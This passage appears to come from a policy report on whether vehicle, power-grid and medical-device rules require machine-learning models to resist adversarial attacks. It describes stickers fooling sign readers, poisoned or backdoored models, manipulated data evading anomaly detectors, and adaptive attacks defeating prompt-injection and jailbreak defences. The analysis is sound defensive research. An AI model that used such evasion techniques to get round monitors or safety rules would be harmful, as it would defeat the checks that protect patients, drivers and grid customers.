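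The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as lawyers at Covington explain in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It does this with a safety case, a document that makes claims about the system's safety and supports them with arguments and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that the car stops at junctions, explain how its camera and map work together, and support the claim with results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The authority reviews the case and audits whether the manufacturer has covered reasonably foreseeable conditions.

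The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of company-wide processes much like the CSMS. According to UN News (2026), this system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system and be audited, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations and other test environments are credible. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said that the rules rely more on these processes, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

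R185 could cover the sticker more easily than R155 does, because a safety rule applies to how the car behaves, whatever the cause. The system must obey traffic law, and a car that drives through a stop sign breaks it. A manufacturer would also struggle to argue that stickers on signs are unforeseeable. The comparison with a human driver is especially unfavourable to the manufacturer, since a careful driver would recognise a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it.

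A manufacturer could still argue that deliberate attacks belong in the R155 assessment, or that its cars are safer than human drivers overall even if an attack occasionally succeeds. Whether an authority accepts this may depend on how it interprets "at least as safe". R185 also doesn't cover many cars that read signs, because they have only driver assistance.

According to Covington's summary in Inside Global Tech, automated driving systems under the new rules "must incorporate cybersecurity and software update capabilities". In a presentation to the UN's cybersecurity task force in April 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out a mismatch between the new rules and R155. The new rules let a company operate a service with automated vehicles and remotely shut down the driving system. R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but an operator is a customer. If someone hacked the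 operator, the vehicles might accept unauthorised requests. The UK proposed adding operator risks to Annex 5, which would close an ordinary network security gap but wouldn't make any model more robust to deceptive inputs.

A guidance and interpretation document will accompany the two texts. It explains how to apply them and creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and its drafters planned to submit a refined version in September 2026. One proposal for the document would widen the reporting of cyber incidents from cases where an attacker has compromised a safety-relevant control unit to any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. That would include attacks that haven't succeeded. A manufacturer might still leave out a fooled camera, arguing that its control unit worked as designed.

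AI seems to play a small part in these texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper that the associations of carmakers and suppliers submitted in December 2025 to clarify a statement on the use of AI in the draft of GTR 26. The published outline of the draft guidance has parts on fallback behaviour, simulation and safety cases, among others, but none specifically on AI. A second phase could add more detailed requirements. The drafting group has asked for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for the final proposals.

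### The UN working group on AI and ISO/PAS 8800

The UN's working group on AI gives its most explicit list of risks to models in vehicles in a draft reference document from May 2026. The list includes data poisoning, lack of robustness, opaque models, data that differ from the training set, and insufficient testing. The document also gives examples of how to manage each risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are for manufacturers and authorities to consider, so the document wouldn't itself be a ground for refusing approval.

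The contributors haven't fully agreed on which risks to include. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that an April catalogue listed 23, while carmakers' and suppliers' associations submitted a version with 14. The UK proposed six more organisational risks, including poor management of the AI supply chain. An April draft of the reference document noted that current rules may need evaluation because AI has particular testing and updating needs. That note is further evidence against Bitkom's view that vehicle regulations already cover everything relevant.

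Progress has been slow. In June 2026 the group told the UN vehicle forum that the document wasn't finished, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), and the forum gave it another year. In July the group's chairs offered to help rework the draft because of "structural shortcomings", and by September the experts were considering a new approach, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports. The group must submit the formal document 12 weeks before the forum's June 2027 session, so the text has to be ready by about the end of March.

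The draft relies partly on ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 complements older standards on electronic faults and on systems that perform inadequately without a fault. The UN group's April catalogue listed it among the sources that could help companies manage the 23 risks, which include data poisoning.

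A manufacturer needs both ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800 to address a sticker that makes a model misread a sign. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, gives the company a way to rate an attacker, while ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification, helps it manage errors in the model. If separate teams apply them, the security team may treat the sticker as a performance problem and the safety team as an attack, so that neither tests it.

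ISO/PAS 8800 has no legal force under R155. The footnote that names ISO/SAE 21434 also names the two older safety standards but not ISO/PAS 8800. If the UN forum publishes a reference document that draws on it, authorities will have a reason to ask about it, much as the FDA's reviewers can ask about AAMI CR515. Manufacturers could still choose a different method.

### Which attacks the rules cover, and where

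R155 easily meets the condition that failure must have a consequence, because an authority can refuse a vehicle type or withdraw an approval or certificate. It also largely meets the other two conditions when an intruder changes a model through the car's network or its updates. Annex 5 covers this attack, and an authority with ordinary cybersecurity skills can judge the access controls that should prevent it.

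A backdoored model from a supplier is a weaker case because, although the text covers it, an authority may be unable to tell whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough. The NIS Cooperation Group's finding suggests that this problem is not limited to AI. It is doubtful that R155's text covers the sticker attack or that authorities can check a manufacturer's defences against it. R185's text fits that attack better, but whether it works as robustness law will depend on what authorities accept in a safety case.

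These conclusions hold only where the UN regulations apply. R155 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals. Fifty-eight parties applied R155 when the forum voted on the spoofing supplement in 2023.

The United States doesn't use R155. The country belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, which covers GTR 26 but not R155 or R185. A global technical regulation doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that parties to the agreement are expected to begin that process but can decline by giving written notice of their reasons. NHTSA asked the public about the draft's technical merit, its fit with US standards, its effect on innovation and any relevant data, but did not ask a specific question about cyber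 attacks. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems.

The car that missed the stop sign in every run was sold in the United States, where its maker didn't need cybersecurity approval. A company that sells the same model in Europe and the United States may build it to meet R155 in both markets, since separate designs cost money. American drivers would then get some of the protection, but their regulator couldn't penalise the company for failing to meet R155.

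## What grid security rules require

American grid companies, unlike American carmakers, must meet cybersecurity standards, and regulators can fine them if they don't. But because the standards don't cover product makers, a utility can use a machine-learning model in its control room without anyone submitting it to a regulator first.

### Who the standards bind

NERC writes the CIP standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding in the United States by approving them. They apply to users, owners and operators of the bulk power system. FERC describes them as "results-based", meaning they don't prescribe a technology and each company decides how best to comply. In April 2024, NERC told the US Department of Energy that there were more than 1,800 registered companies (*Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*).

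The bulk power system consists of the power stations and transmission lines that keep a wide area supplied, and by law it excludes local distribution. In the simulation where altered weather data spoiled a plan for restoring power after a blackout, the model ran a distribution network, so the CIP standards would not normally apply to it.

The standards can cover a model as ordinary software, but they don't specify a result it must achieve, so a company can comply without testing how its models behave under attack.

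### The standards a model could meet

A company starts with CIP-002, which determines how much of the rest applies. It must identify the devices whose failure or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. NERC's definition of a device includes its software and data, so a model's weights count as part of the computer that runs them. The company then rates each system as high, medium or low impact. The main systems of a control centre that oversees a whole region are high impact, and systems shared across a power station of 1,500 megawatts or more are generally medium.

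Most of the detailed duties apply only to these two classes. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), which reviews whether the standards still offer enough protection, reports that most of the technology that runs grid equipment now falls outside the standards. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP–003–11* (2026) approved revised rules for low-impact systems in March. These rules suggest but do not require multi-factor authentication, in which users prove their identity with something in addition to a password.

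CIP-005 requires a protected network zone around high- and medium-impact systems, with traffic crossing the boundary only at controlled points. The company must record a reason for each connection it permits and block all others by default. For the machines inside the zone, CIP-007 requires the company to close unnecessary network ports, control accounts, log suspicious events, guard against malicious code and check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Checking for patches does little to protect a model that can be fooled by altered inputs, because its supplier will rarely have a patch to offer.

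CIP-013 requires a company to have a plan for managing supply-chain risk when it buys high- or medium-impact systems. The plan must cover how suppliers disclose incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how the company verifies that software is genuine and unaltered. The company could use the plan to ask where a model's training data came from, but the standard doesn't require it to. A valid digital signature shows that the model came from the supplier, but a supplier can sign a model that has a backdoor. CIP-013 also doesn't cover contract terms or the supplier's performance, so a company that follows its plan still complies if the supplier refuses to explain how it trained the model.

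CIP-015 adds monitoring inside the protected zone to catch intruders who have already crossed the boundary. FERC approved the latest version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026, according to *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, an article by the grid security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The duties take effect in phases. Many utilities will probably use machine learning to pick out unusual traffic, which gives attackers another model to fool. The standard requires a method for detecting anomalies, but it doesn't require that the method work against someone who makes hostile traffic look normal. In the experiment by Hoque and colleagues, the detector that read only message patterns was vulnerable to this kind of disguise.

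### A load forecast in the control room

Suppose a high-impact control centre uses a model to forecast electricity demand for the next few hours from past demand and a commercial weather feed. An attacker alters the weather data so that the forecast is too low. The setting is realistic. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning forecasts and tools that give control room staff recommendations in real time.

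At first the model runs on the company's office network. An operator reads the forecast and decides how much generation to keep ready. A poor forecast for this evening doesn't harm the grid within 15 minutes, and the operator has time to notice that it looks odd. The company would probably conclude that the model's computer falls outside the CIP standards.

If the company moves the same tool to a server inside the protected zone, the boundary and machine security duties start to apply, because NERC's rules protect every device connected to that network. They apply even though the model still only gives advice. CIP-013 doesn't yet cover devices that qualify only because they're connected to the network, but FERC ordered NERC in 2025 to extend it to them.

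The company then connects the forecast directly to the software that adjusts the output of power stations. A bad forecast can now unbalance supply and demand within minutes, so the model becomes part of a high-impact system. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Standard | Advice from the office network | Advice from inside the protected zone | Automatic control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
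| CIP-002, classification | Probably outside the standards | Inside because of its connection | High impact |
| CIP-005, network boundary | Only where the forecast crosses it | Applies | Applies |
| CIP-007, machine security | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| CIP-013, supply chain | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply yet | Applies |
| CIP-015, monitoring | Doesn't apply | Covers its network traffic | Covers its network traffic |
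| Any duty to test whether altered data can fool the model | None | None | None |

Even under automatic control, the altered weather data could pass every check, and the company could be fully compliant while its forecast goes wrong. The company has permitted the connection to the weather service, so the boundary lets the data through. The data contain no malicious code, the model is the one the supplier shipped, and the traffic looks normal.

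A model that sorts alarms is a harder case for the 15-minute test. If it hides a critical alarm, the operator may not act in time. In August 2003 an alarm system failed at an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't realise they were losing transmission lines in the lead-up to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The explanatory notes to CIP-002 include alarms among the functions a company should consider. A company could still argue that its operator makes the decision, but Alrich's view that the standards don't cover advice applies more clearly to a forecast than to an alarm tool.

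Leaving advice out of the rules also makes sense only if operators can recognise bad advice. In its 2024 comments, NERC expected AI tools to let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. That would ease a shortage of skilled staff, but these operators are less likely than their senior colleagues to notice that someone has manipulated the tool.

### NERC's white paper and roadmap

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. The paper's survey and interviews showed that some control rooms already used AI, so it didn't debate whether they should. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, the paper includes an overview of the cybersecurity risks AI poses to these operations. It focuses mainly on how people and tools work together. It advises companies to make sure operators can question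 a tool's answers, and warns them against filling the time a tool saves with more distractions.

This would help against an attack that produces an implausible answer, but less against one that shifts a forecast by an amount that an ordinary error could explain. According to the white paper, current tools also don't work outside the situations they were trained for, so a solar power model shouldn't be used to predict wind power. An attacker can exploit the same limit by feeding a model data unlike anything in its training set. The white paper is advice, so a company can ignore it without breaking a rule.

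The January 2026 roadmap could have led to binding requirements. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, shows that the roadmap was meant to compare the CIP standards with emerging risks and recommend changes, and that its brief included AI among its examples. NERC began with 34 risks and fully assessed 22. Attacks on AI tools ranked 21st of the 22, ahead only of the risk that regulation lags behind technology. In NERC's example of such an attack, a poisoned dataset makes an automatic system switch voltage equipment back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and some customers lose power.

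NERC scored each risk from 1 to 5 on a set of criteria and averaged the scores. A higher score for existing protection means the industry is better protected.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Existing protection | Final rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply-chain attacks | 4 | 4.67 | 2.57 | 1 |
| Phishing and social engineering | 4.75 | 4.33 | 3.29 | 3 |
| Network-based attacks | 3.75 | 3.67 | 3.43 | 15 |
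| Attacks on AI tools | 2.25 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 21 |

AI came near the bottom because NERC considers an attack unlikely. AI's score for existing protection is the lowest of the four. Two of the four criteria for the likelihood score are whether similar attacks have happened before and whether real attackers are known to use the technique. NERC gives its lowest scores to speculative risks and to techniques that are "hypothetical or academic". The FDA tells device makers not to reason this way. NERC's approach is defensible for an industry with limited money and many older problems, such as unsupported equipment. But it tends to rank any new type of attack low until someone has carried one out.

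NERC also marked which of 16 types of security improvement would reduce each risk. It marked only one for attacks on AI, a plan for responding to incidents. It didn't mark supply-chain management or control of changes to systems, although both could help keep a poisoned dataset out. None of the roadmap's recommendations concerns AI, and AI isn't on its list of emerging risks to keep monitoring.

The work that followed has kept to those recommendations. Buchanan reports that by July 2026 one team had started on multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, and another was studying encryption for grid data that travels over public or telephone company networks. NERC had also prioritized its cloud services project and was taking comments on it until 21 August. Separately, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards in March that let companies run several virtual computers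 on shared hardware. FERC's staff raised AI tools in its 2026 report on CIP audits, but the issue was access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*.

The cloud project could affect AI models more than the rest of this work. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that NERC is exploring a "100-series" of more flexible standards, which would sit alongside the existing ones and better suit cloud and third-party systems. The roadmap lists AI among the main areas where grid companies are adopting the cloud. The new series could therefore make it easier for a utility to use a model that runs on its supplier's computers, where the utility can't draw its own network boundary. Unless the new standards replace the protection of that boundary with something else, such as evidence about the model, utilities might be less protected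 against attacks on AI than they are now.

### Advice on AI in operational technology

The most specific US government advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with Australian and other partner agencies in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) explains the document's four principles to plant owners, who should understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance for it, and build safety and oversight into the system.

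The agencies warn about data poisoning and prompt injection, which the CIP standards don't name. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to a model without giving the model a permanent way back in. In the forecasting example, a model that was wrong couldn't then change a power station's output by itself. This limits what an attacker gains by fooling the model, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

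In a September 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report, Stewart and colleagues recommend a different safeguard: checking a model's output against the physics of the grid, for example to see whether a proposed action would push voltage outside its permitted range. This check can reject a dangerous command whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused it. It wouldn't catch a forecast that is wrong but physically possible. They also recommend testing the model on unusual cases in a detailed grid simulation before use, and caution that models trained on simulated data may have gaps where the simulation omits real conditions.

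The report finds "no widespread regulation for use of AI in the electric sector" and says standards are unlikely to keep up with adoption. It also says many smaller utilities have moved quickly to cloud technology, and probably to AI, because regulators supervise them less closely. Those utilities may need this advice most, but nobody can penalise them for ignoring it. The Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, plans to expand a testbed and tools for AI in the energy sector, which could at least make testing cheaper for utilities that choose to do it.

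### The European rules

European grid companies are subject to two main cybersecurity laws. The NIS2 Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by October 2024, covers medium-sized and large companies in energy and many other sectors. These companies must take proportionate measures against risks to their systems, including supply-chain security, access control, vulnerability handling, and procedures for judging whether the measures work.

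NIS2 has no 15-minute test, so a forecasting tool doesn't fall outside it merely because an operator reads the forecast first. It also defines security broadly, as a system's ability to resist, at a given level of confidence, any event that may compromise data or the services the system offers. A regulator could argue that altered weather data compromise a forecasting service even if nobody has broken into the utility. For the most important companies, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

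The European Commission's network code on electricity cybersecurity, adopted in March 2024, covers electricity flows between countries. Authorities select companies according to how badly a cyberattack on them could disrupt those flows. These companies go through recurring risk assessments and must apply minimum security controls, or advanced ones if their processes are critical. The assessments must consider backdoors introduced through the supply chain. The code was written with ordinary technology products in mind, but a backdoored AI model from a supplier fits the description well.

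Neither law requires anyone to approve a model before a grid company uses it, and neither sets a test for evasion or poisoning. The AI Act separately treats some AI in electricity supply as high-risk.

### What isolation protects

A defender of the grid rules could argue that they protect models without mentioning them. Most simulated grid attacks need access that the rules are supposed to deny. For example, an attacker must control the right meters to corrupt a state estimate, and must be able to query a model to copy it. If a company blocks all unnecessary traffic, an outsider can do neither without breaking in first. Grid sensors are also mostly inside fences and cabinets, so they are harder to reach than a stop sign on a public road.

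This is a strong argument for high-impact control centres, but the isolation has gaps. Measurements from substations often reach the control centre over a telephone company's network, in old formats with no encryption or built-in check that the data are unaltered. CIP-012, the standard for protecting data in transit, covers only links between control centres. NERC considers the unprotected substation data one of the most persistent weaknesses in the grid's defences, and the encryption study is meant to address it. Weather feeds and models trained by suppliers also have to come from outside.

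An attacker can also change the grid's real demand. One of NERC's scenarios involves a hacked 100-megawatt cryptocurrency mine that rapidly switches its machines on and off. The meters would measure this accurately, so a forecasting or control model would receive correct data about a situation the attacker had created to mislead it. Like the sticker on the road sign, this attack doesn't tamper with the model's own data or computer. The mine's owner may have no duties under the CIP standards.

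### How far the grid rules count as robustness law

Violating the CIP standards has consequences. The maximum penalty in the United States is more than $1 million per violation per day, and in 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty on one group of companies for 127 violations. If a company leaves its network open and an intruder alters the weights or training data of a model on a high-impact system, the standards cover the failure, and auditors can check the controls that should have prevented it. The standards therefore meet all three conditions for a de facto robustness law, at least for this kind of attack.

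It is unclear whether the standards cover a backdoored model from a supplier. CIP-013 covers the purchase, but a company can satisfy an auditor with a sound procurement plan and still install the model. The standards don't cover altered weather data from a permitted source or deliberate changes in real demand, because a company breaches no requirement when these fool its model. They also leave out most models that only advise, and place only light requirements on models on low-impact systems.

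The European rules are broader. Under NIS2, a national authority could ask how a utility protects an advisory forecasting model against manipulated data, and could fine the utility if it had done nothing. But the directive doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same model.

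## How robustness is tested and shown to regulators

Like NIS2, the rules applied by the FDA, vehicle approval authorities and CIP auditors leave open what evidence is enough. These reviewers look at different documents, but none of their rules require a figure for how often an attack causes a model to make errors. A company can therefore produce extensive security test results without having tested its model's adversarial robustness.

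### The evidence each regime accepts

| | FDA review | R155 approval | CIP audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence | Risk documents and security test reports | Risk assessment, mitigations and test results | Records for each requirement, including vulnerability assessments |
| Who produces it | The manufacturer, sometimes with outside testers | The manufacturer and its suppliers | The grid company or its contractors |
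| Who checks it | An FDA reviewer, who reads the reports | An authority or technical service, which also tests a sample on a vehicle | Auditors, who compare the records with the standards |
| When | Before sale | Before sale | After the system is in use |
| Where an adversarial test could fit | Tests of controls against threats in the threat model | Tests of mitigations for risks in the risk assessment | Nowhere specific |
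| Minimum robustness of a model | None | None | None |

The FDA's February 2026 guidance recommends four types of testing, among others. The manufacturer should show that it built each security feature it specified and that its controls work against the threats in its threat model. It should also look for vulnerabilities and have penetration testers try to exploit them.

The search for vulnerabilities is the longest part of the list. It includes scanning for known flaws, checking whether an attacker could chain several small weaknesses together, and searching the code for passwords that are built in or easy to guess. The manufacturer should also test the device with malformed and unexpected inputs, which the guidance lists under "robustness", next to fuzz testing. Here "robustness" means that software keeps working when it receives bad data. An image altered to fool a classifier can be a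 valid file, so a device can be robust in this sense and still misread the image.

Penetration test reports should state the testers' expertise, their independence from the developers, and the test's scope, length, methods and findings. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report and explain its reasons for leaving any finding unfixed. These details help the reviewer judge how hard the testers tried, which matters at least as much when testing attacks on models.

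An adversarial test would fit best among the tests of controls. If a manufacturer uses adversarial training to counter evasion, the FDA wants evidence that the training works, but the manufacturer has to include evasion in its threat model first. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a comparison of Korean, US and EU documents, similarly states that a threat model covering AI-specific weaknesses helps the manufacturer choose suitable tests.

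The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices names evasion and poisoning attacks, but the minimum tests it asks for are fuzz and penetration testing. It also asks manufacturers to explain how their testing suits the risks to the model, which a reviewer could use as grounds to request more tests. The final version might raise the minimum. According to Taylor, the FDA took comments until 30 November on its list of guidance priorities, which includes this document.

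Under UNECE's R155, the manufacturer also does most of the testing, but officials repeat some of it. In *Methods and criteria*, Italy's transport ministry (2022) gives a technical service at most three days to review the documents, three for the on-site assessment and two to repeat tests on a vehicle. The team has two or three people and normally gets help from outside experts. Its cybersecurity expert needs a degree in engineering or architecture, five years at a technical service and at least 40 hours of training in R155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The ministry doesn't require experience with machine learning.

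The team scores each checklist item 2, 1 or 0. The vehicle passes if the average is at least 1.7, no item scores 0 and the repeated tests go well. With seven items, a manufacturer could score only 1 on two of them, perhaps including the one on testing, and still pass with an average of 1.71.

The choice of tests is a bigger limitation than the scoring. The Italian team chooses which tests to repeat after reviewing the risk analysis and the tests already done by the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory. If those tests didn't include putting stickers on a road sign, the team has no such test to repeat. R155 lets a technical service run its own tests, but two days is very little time to develop an attack on an unfamiliar model. Other countries' authorities may work differently.

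CIP-010, the NERC standard on configuration changes and vulnerability assessments, requires grid companies to assess their own high- and medium-impact systems at least every 15 months. Staff can do this on paper by reviewing network ports, accounts and known vulnerabilities without touching the system. High-impact systems also need an active assessment at least every 36 months, usually in a test environment that resembles the real one. Companies must record the results and plan how to fix any vulnerabilities they find. At least every three years, NERC's regional bodies audit the companies that run the transmission grid.

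The auditor checks that the company did the vulnerability assessment on time and acted on it. Vulnerability scanners compare software with lists of known flaws, and those lists don't include a load forecast that goes wrong when someone alters the weather data. The test environment would be a good place to try altered weather data, since a failure there wouldn't affect customers, but CIP-010 doesn't require this test.

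### What a robustness test measures

An adversarial test starts with a perturbation limit, usually written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, this is often a maximum change to each pixel, such as 2 of the 255 steps between black and white. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit:

robust accuracy = (cases where f(x + δ) = y for every δ no larger than ε) ÷ (all cases)

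Here x is the original input, y the correct label and δ the change. If ε is zero, the result is ordinary accuracy, which researchers call clean accuracy.

Testers cannot try every possible change to an image, so they run an attack and count the images the model still gets right. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find harmful changes that the first one missed. A manufacturer that uses a weak attack will therefore overstate its model's robustness, even if it reports the result honestly.

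The attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause the model to make an error. Testers often count only cases that the model got right beforehand, since there is no need to attack the others. Two laboratories that count differently, or allow different changes to the input, can get very different rates for the same model.

Limiting how much each pixel can change suits tests of subtle changes to a digital scan. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so testers instead limit its size and vary the distance, angle and light. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change, so tests of prompt injection tend to limit what the attacker controls and how many attempts they get.

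The most informative test uses an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a device blurs each scan slightly before classifying it. The blur may wipe out changes that an attacker calculated for the unprotected classifier, so a standard attack fails and the defence looks effective. An adaptive attacker searches for changes that still fool the classifier after the blur.

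### A hypothetical classifier that passes its security tests

The numbers in this example are invented. A company tests its tumour-detection classifier on 1,000 scans. The perturbation limit is 2 steps per pixel, a change that a radiologist would be unlikely to notice.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered scans | 950 right (95% clean accuracy) |
| Random noise within the limit | 940 right (94%) |
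| Standard attack within the limit | 610 right (61%) |
| Adaptive attack within the limit | 120 right (12%) |
| Fuzz test with 50,000 malformed files | No crashes |
| Ten-day penetration test of the device and its network connections | No way in |

The adaptive attack changes the answer on 830 of the 950 scans that the model got right, a success rate of 87%. The company could still report excellent results on both tests that the FDA's draft lists as a minimum. The penetration testers looked for a way into the device and didn't find one. The fuzz test used random or broken files, and even random noise of the permitted size barely affects the classifier. Only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are harmful, so a tester has to search for them deliberately.

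The penetration test still has some value. If nobody can get into the device or its network connections, an attacker has to alter the scan before it arrives, for example at an outside clinic. The 87% figure shows what happens if an attacker alters the scan, but not how likely that is, so a company needs both results to rate the risk.

### What a certificate proves

Certified robustness methods prove that no successful attack exists within a certain distance of an input, instead of searching for one. One of the most widely used is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A medical device using this method adds different random noise to many copies of a scan, classifies each copy and reports the most common answer.

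Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. No change smaller than the radius R can alter the reported answer:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A standard normal variable is below about 2.33 99% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

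The formula works because altering the scan by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, this shift lowers the winning answer's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The answer still wins if that probability is above one half, which holds when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

A radius of 0.58 is small. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who changes every pixel equally must keep each change below 0.0026 to stay within the radius, and that is less than one step of an ordinary 256-level image. The certificate doesn't cover a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each pixel by half the full range, because that change has a size of 10, about 17 times the radius.

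The company also has to estimate p by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, the company needs 688 copies to say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. More noise would increase the radius for a given p, but would also make the scan harder to read, so p would tend to fall.

The certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong, so a manufacturer should report certified accuracy, the share of cases that are both correct and certified at a stated radius. Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At a given radius, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the smoothed model's robust accuracy, and the smoothed model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so it does not cover a hospital that runs the original classifier because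 it is faster.

### What zero successful attacks prove

A manufacturer that can't certify its model may instead report that every attack failed. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts on randomly chosen scans and none succeeds. If the true success rate were q, the chance of no successes would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is about 0.99%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%.

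This bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as the 300 in the test. If the testers used random noise, they learned almost nothing about an adaptive attack, which succeeds 87% of the time in the example above. The attempts must also be independent, because 300 slight variations of one altered scan provide much less evidence than 300 separate scans.

Even a true success rate of 1% may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. Someone with 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Small tests can't rule out much higher rates. Wang and colleagues' car tests included three runs of each failed combination, and three failures in three runs, taken alone, are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. Their 28 failed combinations together are stronger evidence, but a carmaker that tested one sticker three times would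 have shown very little.

### Defences that stronger attacks broke

Past results give regulators good reason to ask who designed the attacks. Vassilev and colleagues mention ten detection methods and thirteen defences, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined another nine published defences. Seven of the nine relied on making it hard for an attacker to calculate which changes to an input would help. Some, for example, added a step that a standard attack couldn't work through, but the harmful inputs still existed. The researchers replaced such steps with approximations and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

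The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A regulator who had relied on the original papers would have been badly misled, even if the tests were done in good faith.

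A 2026 result from power grids is similar but less alarming. Hoque and colleagues' attack detector did much worse against attacks designed to fool it, but those attacks weren't physically possible, so its low scores are a poor estimate of the danger to a utility. The researchers also tested it with realistic changes, and a utility should ask its supplier for that kind of evidence.

Adversarial training is one of the defences that survived the 2018 attacks, and it has improved since. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, against a strong collection of attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 steps. The model still misclassified about one image in four, on a task much simpler than diagnosis or driving.

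Adaptive tests are expensive because expert attackers are scarce, but AI may make them cheaper. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) measured whether language models could break published defences without help. One AI agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so current agents would probably do better. Manufacturers could use such agents to test their products thoroughly, and attackers could use them too.

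### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers

The main international standards on testing neural networks for robustness are in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the methods and groups them as statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to choose and use formal methods, which prove that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in a given range.

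Part 2 names several properties that a company might want to prove. Stability, for example, means that the network's answer stays the same throughout a defined range of inputs, and sensitivity concerns how much the output varies. A manufacturer could use these terms to tell an authority exactly what it has proved and for which inputs, which would be more useful than a general claim that the model is robust.

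The series sets no minimum robustness for a tumour classifier or sign reader. The company chooses which property to prove and over what range of inputs, and it could choose a range so narrow that the proof is easy and nearly worthless. Formal methods also require a lot of computation for large networks, and a range of pixel values poorly describes how a sticker looks from a moving car. R155 doesn't mention the series, so carmakers have no particular reason to use it for approval.

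### What manufacturers publish

A hospital can't read a manufacturer's FDA submission to find out how well a device resists attacks. It can read the public summary, which usually contains little about security. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examines the summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 91 (54%) mentioned cybersecurity, though a mention may be a single sentence saying that the company did some testing.

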